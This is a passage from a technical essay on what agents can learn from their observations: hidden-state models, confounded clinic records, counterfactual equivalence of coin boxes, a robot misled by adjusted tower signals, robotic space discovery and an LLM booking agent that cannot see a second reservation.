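| Second hold, after readings 1 and 1 | hold | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| Second hold, after readings 0 and 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These five situations are the states of the joint model, which predicts actions and readings together. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment alone, which predicts readings only for actions that the controller might take. Given any other action, the restricted model returns a failure symbol and enters a permanent failure state. Here it has six states, the five in the table and the failure state. The first and last rows give the same chance of a 1, but they can't be merged because they allow different actions.

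Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one. If two histories give the same probabilities for all future actions and readings together, they also give the same probabilities for readings after any action the controller might take. Each ordinary state of the restricted model is therefore one joint state or several merged ones, and the restricted model has at most one state more than the joint model. Its probabilities come from a division:

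P(reading | action) = P(action and reading) / P(action),

where all three probabilities depend on the current joint state. Two joint states might merge if, for instance, they differ only in how often the agent chooses each of the same two actions.

So two environments that produce the same joint behaviour with a given controller have the same restricted model, however different they are otherwise. For example, the controller never holds three times in a row, so it can't tell the original environment from one where the bit survives two holds in a row but is redrawn on the third. A controller that did hold three times could tell them apart. After three readings of 1, a third hold gives another 1 with probability 0.79 in the original environment and 0.5 in the new one, so a few dozen such runs would be enough.

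Baltieri and colleagues therefore warn anyone who studies what an AI system has learned. A compact model that a system learns from its own runs may describe how the system and its environment behave together, but may not predict what the environment would do under other actions.

### Watching someone else choose

The division above gives the true effect of each action because the controller chooses its actions from its own readings, which are part of the history. It can give the wrong answer if someone else chooses the actions using information the watcher doesn't have.

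Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments, A and B. Physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. Treatment A would cure the youngest 40 per cent of all patients, and B would cure a smaller share, say the youngest 30 per cent. An agent sees which treatment each patient gets and who recovers, but doesn't know the patients' ages.

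| Treatment | Recovery among patients who get it from the physicians | Recovery if every patient got it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 37.5% | 30% |

A looks useless to the watching agent because the physicians give it only to people too old to benefit. B looks better than it is because the oldest patients never get it. If the agent took over and chose the treatment with the better record, it would choose B, which is the worse treatment.

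More records wouldn't help. In a second clinic, treatment A might cure nobody, while everything else stays the same. The agent would see the same records there, but B would be the better choice. The records are compatible with any cure rate for A from 0 to 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of patients never get A and any number of them might have recovered with it. For B, the possible range is 30 to 50 per cent.

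If the agent also knew the patients' ages, it would see that no young patient ever gets A. It would then know what was missing from the records, but it couldn't tell what A does for young patients until someone gave it to them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* treats the same clinic as a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses the treatments itself and learns from the results. If it ignores age when choosing, the recovery rates it sees will approach 40 and 30 per cent.

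### Agents that can pursue many goals

Many agents have a different policy for each goal. Someone who knows such an agent's policies for a wide range of goals can learn much more about its environment than someone who knows only one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the agent is competent enough, its policies determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.

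They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then moving from it to another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

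In the proof, the agent's goals work like bets. Suppose a robot can try to climb a slippery ramp, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Its goal is to make ten attempts and correctly bet whether "at most k" or "more than k" will succeed, and its first action places the bet. The probability that at most two attempts succeed is 0.38, and the probability that at most three succeed is 0.65. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 2 or less, and on "at most k" when k is 3 or more. Anyone who sees it switch at 3 can conclude that the chance of climbing the ramp is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more attempts would narrow this range.

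If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is 0.072 at a depth of 101 and 0.0072 at a depth of 10,001. The bound is much weaker relative to P when the transition is rare. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be about 0.005, five times the probability.

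Simpler bets also work. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) lets the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot on the ramp would rather bet on three failures (probability 0.343) than on one success (0.3), but would rather bet on one success than on four failures (0.240). These two choices show that its chance of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents with deterministic policies and δ below ½, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the bound of Richens and colleagues.

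The depth of the goals matters because an agent can do well at short-term goals while knowing very little. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

They also tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 per cent.

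Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result that requires only good average performance on the bets and allows random choices. If each bet covers n attempts and the average shortfall is d, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5d, plus terms of order 1/n. The constants 1.73 and 1.5 come from one setting of a free parameter in the proof, and other settings can lower one by raising the other. Longer bets shrink only the terms that depend on n, so if d stays at 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.015.

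These theorems limit how different two worlds can be if the same agent is competent in both. Suppose an agent met the conditions of Richens and colleagues in two worlds with the same states and actions. The method uses only the agent's policy, so it would give the same estimates for both worlds. No transition probability could then differ between the worlds by more than the sum of the two error bounds. No such limit applies to the simple controller of the hidden bit, because it does only one thing.

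Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They do not show that the agent plans with this model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their method also requires knowing the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, even in principle, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. For example, a robot that turns left at a fork may want coffee and expect it to be on the left, or want tea and expect the tea to be there.

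The model may also be false. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that the agent is competent according to its own model, the same method recovers that model instead of the true dynamics.

### When the agent can't see the state

Sensory equivalence becomes a problem for these theorems once the agent has only readings to go on. Cifuentes proves that a similar bound still holds, even if the agent also chooses at random. The agent must be near-optimal, with δ below ½, for goals of depth 2n + 1, where n is again the number of attempts. The error is then at most

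√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.081 for 100 attempts and 0.0066 for 10,000. The method fails if δ is ½, because an agent could then choose its side of every bet by tossing a coin.

Hiding the state doesn't change the bound, because the agent doesn't need to see the state to win these bets. Its first action picks a side of the bet, and only that choice requires any knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random, and it will eventually have tried the relevant action in the relevant state n times, whether or not it notices. Cifuentes adds that this argument depends on the agent having unlimited time, and that the result might be false if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

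The more important condition is that the goals are about the true states. In the version of the tiger puzzle where the sounds are as random as coin flips, the agent can't hear whether the tiger stays put or moves at random while it listens. Suppose the agent has to bet on whether the tiger will stay on the left more than 75 of the first 100 times the agent listens while the tiger is there. Betting on "more than 75" always wins if the tiger stays put and almost never wins if it moves at random. A competent agent has to pick the right side, so we can tell from its choice which world it is in.

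But the agent could never have learned this from its readings, so the information would have to come from somewhere else, such as its designer. If someone told it after each bet whether it had won, it could learn which side to pick, but only because those reports would change the interface. The theorem shows that an agent can be competent at all goals about hidden states only if it has information that its sensors may be unable to supply, so it gives no way around sensory equivalence.

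Cifuentes also considers goals about readings. If every state gives the same reading, the best policies for such goals don't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't recover those probabilities from the agent's choices. More generally, such goals can't separate worlds with the same interface, so the interface is the most we can recover from an agent with such goals. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden world we can recover in cases between these extremes.

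Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for agents that bet on future readings. Different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on all goals up to a given depth, so good performance doesn't reveal the hidden kernel. It does show that the agent's memory keeps two histories apart if they call for clearly different bets. With the hidden bit, for example, an agent that has just reset and is about to hold should expect a 1 with probability 0.68 if its last reading was 1, and 0.32 if it was 0. To bet well, it has to remember that last reading.

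An agent may also have to remember which of several worlds it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see the current state but have to work out from experience which dynamics apply. For example, two buildings may have corridor forks that look the same, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. A sign at the entrance shows which building the agent is in. An agent that does well in both buildings must reach the fork with different memories in each.

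Yamin and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much the agent's memories must differ between the two buildings. Suppose that in each building the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most a tenth of what it would lose by a wrong turn, after allowing for discounting and for the chance of reaching the fork. The probability distributions over its memory states at the fork must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Without the sign, or some other difference in what the agent sees before the fork, the two distributions would be identical, so no agent could do this well in both buildings. If the buildings differed only in the colour of the entrance carpet, and the exit were on the left in both, the agent could forget the colour and still find its way out.

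## Three environments that differ only in what would have happened

In the clinic, an agent that chose the treatments itself could learn what the physicians' records didn't show. But some worlds look the same to an agent even if it can try every policy. Armstrong describes three environments in which the agent acts once, choosing between two actions that each have two equally likely outcomes. We can picture each environment as a box with a left and a right cover and a coin under each. The agent may lift only one cover.

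1. In the first box, chance acts after the choice. The box tosses a coin only when the agent lifts its cover.
2. In the second box, the left coin has landed before the agent arrives. The box still tosses the right coin only when the agent lifts its cover.
3. In the third box, a single hidden toss beforehand has fixed both coins, so they always show the same side.

In all three boxes, the agent sees heads half the time and tails half the time, whichever cover it lifts. A policy can only decide which cover to lift, so no policy can distinguish the boxes. A million restarts would only give better estimates of the same two probabilities.

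Armstrong calls two environments m-equivalent if, under every policy, every history of up to m turns has the same probability in both of continuing in any given way. They are equivalent if this holds for every m, as it does for the three boxes. An agent can never work out which of two equivalent environments it is in.

### Several agents, one resolution of chance

Suppose the agent lifts the left cover and sees heads. If it had lifted the right cover, it would also have seen heads in the third box. The first box would have tossed the right coin instead of the left, and either side could have come up.

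To make this comparison precise, Armstrong imagines several agents sharing an environment without affecting each other. If two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, they move to the same next state and get the same reading. The agents therefore share a complete list of how every chance event turns out, including events that none of them triggers. Armstrong calls this list an "environment policy", but "resolution of chance" is harder to confuse with the agent's own policy. The list's probability is the product of its entries' probabilities.

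Now give each of n agents a policy π and a history h of up to m turns. The probability that they all see their assigned histories is

Σ P(R) × P(h₁ | R, π₁) × ⋯ × P(hₙ | R, πₙ),

where the sum runs over all resolutions R. Two environments are m-counterfactually equivalent if they give the same sum for every such collection of policies and histories. With one agent, the sum is simply the probability of its history, which is why counterfactual equivalence guarantees ordinary equivalence.

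Two agents are enough to distinguish the third box from the others. Suppose one lifts the left cover and sees heads, while the other lifts the right cover and sees tails. The first box has four resolutions, each with probability ¼, and only one fits both histories, so the joint probability is ¼. In the second box, the left coin is already heads with probability ½ and the right toss gives tails with probability ½, so the joint probability is again ¼. In the third box, neither of the two resolutions fits both histories, so the joint probability is 0.

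| Left cover, right cover | First box | Second box | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| heads, tails | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| tails, heads | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| tails, tails | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

A single agent can estimate only how often each cover shows heads, and that is ½ in every column.

Copying a box is different from sharing a resolution of chance, and it can distinguish two boxes that are counterfactually equivalent. Suppose someone duplicated a box before the agent acted and then lifted the left cover of both copies. With the second box the two coins would always match, but with the first they would match only half the time, because each copy would make its own toss.

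Armstrong's earlier technical note, *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, used a definition closer to copying. Under that definition, we infer the hidden state at the moment of choice from what the agent saw, then rerun the world from that state with fresh chance events. After heads on the left, tails on the right has probability ½ in the first box and 0 in the third. But this definition also separates the first box from the second if we rerun the same action. The 2018 definition doesn't, because it holds every chance event fixed, including those after the choice.

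### Moving all the chance to the start

In the second box, one toss happens before the agent's choice instead of after it. Armstrong proves that we can move all the randomness in any POMDP to the start in this way, for any finite number of turns. The result is a counterfactually equivalent environment in which only the starting state is random and everything after it runs like a Moore machine.

In the proof, a whole resolution of chance is drawn at the start and becomes part of the state. Each new state consists of an original state, a resolution and the turn number. When the agent acts, the resolution determines the result for that turn, state and action. The state includes the turn number because the same action in the same original state can have different results on different turns. Each resolution keeps its original probability and leads to the same readings for the same actions, so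 all the joint probabilities stay the same.

This construction is very wasteful. The first box has five states, one before the choice and four for the possible combinations of cover and coin. With two actions, there are ten pairs of state and action, and a resolution could send each pair to any of the five states. Including the choice of starting state, that makes 5 × 5¹⁰ resolutions. Multiplying by five original states and two turn numbers gives 488,281,250 states. (This count leaves out the ways of resolving the readings, which always match the state here.)

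Only four of these resolutions have a probability above zero, so eight states are enough. Four are starting states, one for each row of the table, and four are outcomes. This smaller environment is a box in which both coins have been lying under their covers from the beginning, after two separate tosses.

The construction needs more states as the number of turns grows. No deterministic environment with countably many states could match a fair coin tossed forever, although Armstrong writes that the construction has countably many in the limit. At least one starting state would have a positive probability, say 0.001, and would fix the whole sequence of tosses. Any particular sequence of ten fair tosses has a probability of only 1/1,024, so by the tenth toss the two environments would give that state's sequence different probabilities.

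*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first published in 2000) avoids this limit by putting an endless list of random numbers into the starting state. At each step, the world uses the next number to determine the next state. Ng and Jordan wanted to compare policies in a simulator by running them all on the same few lists, so that no policy would look better just because it had luckier draws. They tested the method on problems including riding a simulated bicycle.

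In the simplest version, a single number decides the result of whichever action the agent takes. If numbers below ½ mean heads under either cover, this turns the first box into the third. Every policy still gets the same average score, so the new environment is equivalent to the old one, but not counterfactually equivalent. Using a separate number for each cover would preserve both kinds of equivalence.

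### What there is to learn

In a deterministic environment, an agent that knows the rules can learn only about the starting state. Armstrong uses this to define a pure learning process. We take a deterministic environment that is counterfactually equivalent to the original and give each starting state a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of the process after any history is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each starting state given that history.

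In the eight-state box, for example, we could give 1 to the starting states where the left coin shows heads and 0 to the others. The value is then the probability that the left coin shows heads. It starts at ½, moves to 1 or 0 if the agent lifts the left cover, and stays at ½ if it lifts the right one. No policy can change the expected value of a pure learning process, because the agent's actions don't affect which state the world started in.

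Armstrong's "universality" theorem shows that we can use any deterministic environment that is counterfactually equivalent to the original. The version with 488,281,250 states and the version with eight give the same pure learning processes. To prove this, Armstrong groups starting states that lead to the same history under each deterministic policy. Corresponding groups have the same total probability in both environments. No history can distinguish the members of a group, so we can assign each member the group's average number without changing the value of the process.

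Ordinary equivalence is not enough for this. Consider a process that starts at ½ and becomes 1 after heads or 0 after tails, whichever cover the agent lifts. In the third box, the agent learns the same fact under either cover, and this is a pure learning process because its value is the probability that the hidden toss came up heads. In the first box, the agent's choice of cover determines which of two facts it learns, and the process is not a pure learning process. The starting state "left heads, right tails" would need the number 1 to give a value of 1 after heads on the left, but the number 0 to give a value of 0 after tails on the right.

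### A fact about the world or about its description?

In Pearl's hierarchy, an intervention question ("doing") asks what the agent will see if it lifts the right cover. A counterfactual question ("imagining") asks what it would have seen under the right cover, given that it lifted the left one and saw heads. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes intervention questions as typically about the future and counterfactual questions as about an event that has already happened. Every intervention question has the same answer for all three boxes, and only the third box differs on counterfactual questions.

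According to *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), experiments can't determine the joint probability of the results of two alternative actions without further assumptions. For instance, if we assume that the right coin never shows tails when the left would show heads, the disputed probability is 0, but the agent can't check that assumption.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) traces this limit to the fact that a patient, or one run of a box, can go through a given causal process only once. It also shows that experiments can answer some other counterfactual questions. For example, an agent could note which cover it was inclined to lift and then let a random device choose. Over many runs, it would learn what the right cover shows when it was inclined to lift the left one, though it would still see only one coin per run.

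One answer is that the difference is a fact about the world. A single event fixed both coins in the third box, and anyone who could lift both covers would always find a match. Pearl takes this view much further. Beckers (2025) explains in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that Pearl assumes a true deterministic model underlies every probabilistic one. Every counterfactual question then has an answer, even if nobody can find it.

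The other answer is that the environments differ only in how we describe them. The statistician Philip Dawid objects to adding hidden variables just to make every outcome determined, and considers counterfactuals meaningless where no real property corresponds to those variables. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, treats counterfactual assumptions as choices we add to what experiments can test. In an invented drug trial, the average health score is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice takes the lower dose and scores 5. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, she would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose. If their ranks are reversed, she would have scored 12.6. Models built on either assumption predict the same trial results.

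Even the ¼ for the first box depends on the assumption that the two coins' results are independent. Armstrong's definition adds this assumption to the box's transition probabilities, which give only the chances for each coin separately. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, instead calculate the range of probabilities across all compatible causal models. For heads on the left and tails on the right, their formulas allow any probability from 0 to ½. The probability is ½ if the coins always show opposite sides.

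The choice of model can affect what we conclude from past mistakes. Lally and colleagues looked for changes in actions that would have improved earlier runs in a simulated frozen lake. Policies designed to work under every compatible model had an average worst-case score of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for policies based on one popular causal model.

As a compromise, Beckers proposes that we treat the results of alternative actions as independent if the model includes every real cause, because nothing real is left that could link them. The probability is then ¼ in the first box if its description is complete, and 0 in the third if the hidden toss really happened. This makes the disagreement easier to settle, because we can ask whether a common cause exists, though the agent can't find out by lifting one cover at a time.

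We can save the random numbers from a computer simulation and rerun the program with a different action. This shows what the program would have done, but not necessarily what would have happened in the world it simulates. As Ng and Jordan's method shows, two programs can simulate the same box correctly and still give different results for the other cover.

If heads wins a prize, every policy wins half the time in all three boxes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that treatment decisions should not depend on outcomes that never occur, and by that standard the boxes are equally good. But someone might also care whether their choice made them miss a prize. If they see tails, choosing the other cover would have given them an even chance of winning in the first two boxes and no chance in the third.

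## What a robot can learn about where it is

The three boxes differed in a way that no single reading could show. A robot also has to work out its position from readings, and different situations can produce the same readings. Such matches can mislead a robot about where it is, but a robot that starts with no notion of space can also use them to build a map.

### Three towers

Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, simulate a robot that moves on a plane and locates itself by the strength of the signals from three towers. A second agent, called the producer, knows everything about the robot and sets the towers' power to try to make the robot end up in one place while estimating that it is in another.

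A tower with power s gives a reading of s/(1 + d²) at distance d. The robot knows where the towers stand and assumes each still has the power it had at calibration, so it can turn each reading into a distance and draw a circle of that radius around the tower. If the towers don't stand in a line, the three circles can meet at only one point, and the robot takes that point as its position.

Suppose the towers stand at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), each with a calibrated power of 100. The robot is at (3, 4), and the producer wants its estimate to be (6, 2). Each tower then needs a power of

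100 × (1 + D²) / (1 + E²),

where D is the tower's distance from the robot's true position and E is its distance from the false one.

| Tower | D² | E² | Power needed | Robot's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 40 | 63 | 2.44 |
| (10, 0) | 65 | 20 | 314 | 4.76 |
| (0, 10) | 45 | 100 | 46 | 0.99 |

A robot that really was at (6, 2), among towers with their normal power, would get the same three readings.

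LaValle, Center and colleagues (2024), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, supply the terms for describing this. The robot's intrinsic model consists of the states it takes into account, a rule for how its actions change them, and a rule for what its sensors read in each. For this robot, the states are positions on the plane, and the towers' power never changes. The extrinsic model describes the same situation as an ideal outside observer would. Its states include the three powers, and its rules include the producer's actions. (Ay and Löhr's intrinsic and extrinsic σ-algebras are something else, since both are sets of distinctions about the true world.)

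An estimate is plausible if at least one state in the intrinsic model fits it. A plausible estimate is an illusion if none of the states that fit it corresponds to the true state of the world. The estimate (6, 2) is an illusion.

The producer can easily fail to create one. If it raised the second tower to 314 and left the others alone, the robot would infer distances of 5 from the first tower and 4.47 from the second. Those towers are 10 apart, so circles drawn around them at those distances would not touch. No position would fit the readings, so the estimate would be implausible.

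More towers make the producer's task harder. With one tower, the robot can only place itself somewhere on a circle, and the producer can choose almost any radius. With two, the circles still meet for a range of powers. With three, almost any small change in power makes the readings implausible. The exceptions are changes that adjust all three powers together by the formula above, as Medici and colleagues' producer does, so LaValle and colleagues' claim that any small change has this effect is slightly too strong.

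### Leading the robot astray

In the simulations, the robot starts at (20, 30) with a correct estimate of its position, and its goal is (40, 40). At each step it calculates the move from its estimated position to the goal and makes 30 per cent of that move. The producer's goal is to bring the robot to (0, 0) while the robot's estimate reaches (40, 40).

The robot always heads from its estimated position towards its goal, so the producer can draw it back to the south-west only by making the estimate overshoot the goal. With the control settings that Medici and colleagues report, the producer's first change shifts the estimate from (20, 30) to about (48, 55), while the robot has moved to (26, 33). The robot then turns back towards its goal at (40, 40), which actually takes it towards (0, 0). The run ends after 31 steps, with the robot almost at (0, 0) and its estimate almost at the goal.

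This robot accepts a jump of nearly 38 units after a move of less than 7 because it bases each estimate on the latest readings alone. Medici and colleagues also simulate a robot that rejects any estimate too far from the previous one. To reach the same result with this robot, the producer has to shift the estimate in 64 small steps. The robot checks only the size of each shift and still doesn't compare the shift with the move it has just made.

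### One run and every run

Deceiving one robot on one run is much easier than making two worlds sensorily equivalent, which requires the same readings for every sequence of actions. The producer of the readings relies on the robot's goal and its rule for choosing moves, so it has to keep the readings plausible only along the resulting path. If the robot paused for a step to test its surroundings, its estimate of where it is could still shift, and a robot that tracked its own moves would notice.

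In an example from LaValle and colleagues, a robot on a number line measures its position from a landmark, and the producer moves the landmark one unit while the robot stands still. If the robot's model has its position change only when it commands a move, no position fits both the prediction and the new reading. The same check would have protected the robot among the towers. In the simulation, each move has exactly the intended effect, so a robot that started from a correct estimate and added up its moves would always know where it was. A real robot's wheels slip, so it would have to tolerate small mismatches, which the producer could exploit.

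Adding up moves doesn't help if the estimate is wrong from the start. Suppose someone switches the robot on at (3, 4) after the producer has set the powers to 63, 314 and 46. If the producer then left the powers alone, the robot could detect the deception by taking one step east, since the three circles would no longer meet at a point. But if the producer can adjust the powers before every reading, it can keep the estimate three units too far east and two units too far south wherever the robot goes. Each move then changes the true and estimated positions by the same amount, so the robot's record of its moves matches the tower readings. With these sensors, this starting situation is sensorily equivalent to starting at (6, 2) among normal towers, because the robot gets the same readings in both for every sequence of actions.

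The robot could still tell (3, 4) from (6, 2) with a sensor that doesn't depend on signal strength. With a compass and a directional antenna, it would find the first tower 53 degrees south of west from (3, 4) and 18 degrees south of west from (6, 2). A fourth tower outside the producer's control would also help.

The robot could also use a larger model, in which the towers' powers may vary. If it put no limits on them, every position would fit the readings with some choice of powers. The robot would no longer be under an illusion, because its true position would be among the candidates, but it would have learned nothing about where it was. Medici and colleagues suggest that future robots might use better motion models or allow for a producer, and expect this to leave fewer plausible estimates. A better motion model would leave fewer, but allowing for a producer would leave more unless the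 robot also knew something about the producer's limits.

If the towers' powers are unknown but constant, the robot can find its position by taking readings in two places, with a known move between them. For each tower, the ratio of the two readings depends only on the two distances, not on the power. Each ratio confines the starting position to a curve, and the curves from three towers usually meet at only one point.

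Some environments match under every action even without a producer. Weinstein and LaValle (2024) study such pairs in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*. In their simplest example, one robot moves around a circle and another along an endless line. If the line repeats the circle's scenery at intervals of one lap, neither robot can ever tell which environment it is in, whatever sensor it has. Weinstein and LaValle prove that two environments match in this way exactly when a bisimulation links them, much as in Moore's machines. Their models are also deterministic.

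A robot that could drop a pebble might be able to tell the circle from the line. It would find the pebble again after one lap of the circle, but on the line it could travel forever in one direction without seeing it again.

Engineers may also want robots to create an illusion for another robot, for example to test it in surroundings the engineers can't provide. In *Reality as a simulation of reality*, Shell and O'Kane (2019) study what this takes and find that some robots may be able to simulate others only more slowly than real time. In their experiment with several robots, one navigated an effectively endless field of obstacles.

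### Ranking robots by what they can distinguish

The compass, the record of moves and the pebble each let the robot distinguish situations that it would otherwise confuse. In *On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots*, O'Kane and LaValle (2006) use this idea to rank robots. They treat a robot as a collection of basic sensing and moving abilities, and compare robots by how their information develops as they act. In *Dominance and equivalence for sensor-based agents*, O'Kane and LaValle (2007) explain informally that one robot dominates another if it can simulate the other.

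A robot with a compass and a tower receiver dominates one with only the receiver, because it can ignore the compass and still learn everything the other can. If two worlds look alike to the stronger robot, they also look alike to the weaker one. This ranking is only partial, because some robots can't be compared. A robot with only a bumper and one with only a light meter can each detect things the other can't, so neither dominates.

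LaValle's *Sensor lattices* similarly compares single sensors by the set of states that each reading leaves open. A sensor that reports the distance to a tower dominates one that only reports whether the tower is within 5 units, because the first reading determines the second. The σ-algebra of distinctions that the first sensor can make therefore contains the second's.

### Space as what movement can undo

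The robot among the towers knows from the start that it is on a plane and only has to find out where on the plane it is. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) ask in *Discovering space* how a robot could discover that there is a plane at all. Their robot receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors, without knowing what either set means.

Laflaquière and colleagues build on an idea that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré put forward in the late nineteenth century. If an object in front of us moves to the left, we can restore our earlier view of it by moving the same distance to the left. If the object changes colour, we can't restore the view by moving. So an agent with no prior idea of position can identify changes of position as the changes that its own actions can undo. Laflaquière and colleagues call these changes compensable.

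In symbols, let φₑ(m) be the sensor reading when the environment is in state e and the robot's motors are in state m. The environment changes from e to e′ while the motors stay at m. The robot then looks for a motor state m′ such that

φₑ′(m′) = φₑ(m).

This equation describes a sensory match between two different situations, like the match between the two positions among the towers. From the match alone, the robot couldn't tell that anything had moved. But it knows that its motors have gone from m to m′, and it can collect many such pairs. The robot can then learn about the space it shares with objects by listing the motor changes that undo some change in the environment, whatever objects are present.

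Laflaquière and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with a fixed base, three segments of length 1 and four joints. The arm has a simple eye at its tip, made of a pinhole with six light receptors behind it. The environment is an object made of ten points of light, and the object can slide across the plane without turning. Occasionally the arrangement of the lights also changes at random, which counts as a change in the object and not in its position.

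The simulation has four stages.

1. *Group the joint settings.* Four joints control only three quantities, the eye's two coordinates and its direction, so many joint settings place the eye identically. The robot groups settings that always give the same reading as each other, whatever the environment is like. Laflaquière and colleagues call each group a point of view.
2. *Undo changes.* The object moves to a new place, and the robot looks for a point of view that restores the earlier reading. If it finds one, it keeps it. If not, it returns to its previous setting and waits for the next change.
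3. *Draw a map.* The robot measures how far apart the stored points of view are in terms of joint angles. A program then arranges them in two or three dimensions, keeping close neighbours close.
4. *Correct the distances.* The same movement of the object can be undone from many starting points. The robot's answering movements should all count as equally long, so the program gives them their average length and redraws the map. It does this ten times.

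The object visited every position on a square grid, and the robot compensated for its movement in 648 cases. (The paper gives the grid as both 62 by 62 and 64 by 64, but the number of positions within reach fits 62 by 62.) Nearly all the other positions would have required the eye to leave the simulated area, but the search also failed for one position within reach. The 648 points of view covered that area evenly, and the eye faced the same way in all of them.

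The first map showed correctly which locations were neighbours, but its distances were wrong. In three dimensions it looked like a tube, and the program could flatten it only by cutting it open. After the corrections, the two-dimensional map was an affine copy of the true grid, so straight lines stayed straight and parallel lines stayed parallel.

Laflaquière and colleagues then used the maps to plan short routes between three randomly chosen pairs of points. With the first map, the eye followed curved paths across the plane. With the corrected map, its paths were as straight as the grid and the hole around the arm's base allowed.

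To save computing time, the simulation used the arm's known geometry to group the joint settings, and the object's true displacement to find the movement that would undo it. A robot without this knowledge would have to search by trying movements and comparing readings. So the experiment shows that the readings contain enough structure to build the map, but not that the robot could build it unaided. The method also needs the object to stay still while the robot searches. If one of several objects moved, following it with the eye would change the view of all the others, so the robot would have to compensate for only part of what it saw.

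Even with unlimited practice, the robot could not learn the absolute scale or orientation of its map of the plane. If the arm, the object and all the distances between them were twice as large, and the lights twice as bright, every joint setting would give the same reading. The two worlds are sensorily equivalent. The robot can't tell them apart by comparing movements, because it learns only how its possible movements relate to one another, and those relations are the same in both worlds.

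What counts as space for the robot also depends on what it and its surroundings can do. Because the object never turned, the robot treated turning its own eye as a non-spatial change and left it off the map. If the object could also move towards or away from the plane in which the arm moves, the robot could not undo that movement and would take it for a change in the object itself. If the robot could adjust the sensitivity of its eye, it could cancel out a change in the brightness of the lights, and brightness would appear on its map as an extra dimension of space.

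## A booking assistant that cannot see the second reservation

The robot arm in the last section can't learn the absolute scale of its map, but it can plan its movements without knowing the scale. Other hidden facts matter more. Suppose a user tells a booking assistant, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The assistant is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads the conversation so far and chooses each next step, such as searching the database, asking a question or cancelling a reservation. It should cancel the reservation if there is only one in that name, but ask which one the user means if there are two. The search tool returns only the first match, so the assistant sees one reservation either way.

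In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem and test dozens of models on it. They start from the linguistic idea of a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is exactly one such reservation. By their standard, an agent may act only if, for each presupposition, it has seen that the claim is true, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses its assumption while the act can still be undone.

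### Equivalent until the first question

In their analysis, a world consists of the records, the tools, the user and the operator's standing instructions. The agent can read (look something up without changing anything), ask the user a question, or act. Two worlds with the same instructions are observationally equivalent if every permitted read gives each possible result with the same probability in both.

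This condition is weaker than sensory equivalence because it covers only reads. The two worlds have the same interface until the agent asks the user something or acts, after which the user may answer differently in each.

Zhao and colleagues' first proposition is that if worlds are observationally equivalent, a given policy has the same probability in each of acting before it asks its first question. We can prove this by following the transcript, which records the agent's moves and their results.

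1. At the start, the transcript contains only the instructions, which are the same in both worlds.
2. Suppose that after some number of moves, every possible transcript has the same probability in both worlds. The policy chooses the next move from the transcript alone, so each choice also has the same probability in both.
3. If the agent asks or acts, we stop. If it reads, each result has the same probability in both worlds, so each longer transcript does too.
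4. By induction, the two worlds give the same probability to every transcript up to the first question or act. Adding up the transcripts that end in an act gives the same total for both.

So if an assistant cancels Sophia Silva's only reservation without asking 95 per cent of the time, it will also cancel one without asking 95 per cent of the time when she has two. The policy includes the model, its prompt and any software that checks its actions, so a more capable model can't avoid this result.

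### Worlds that merely look alike

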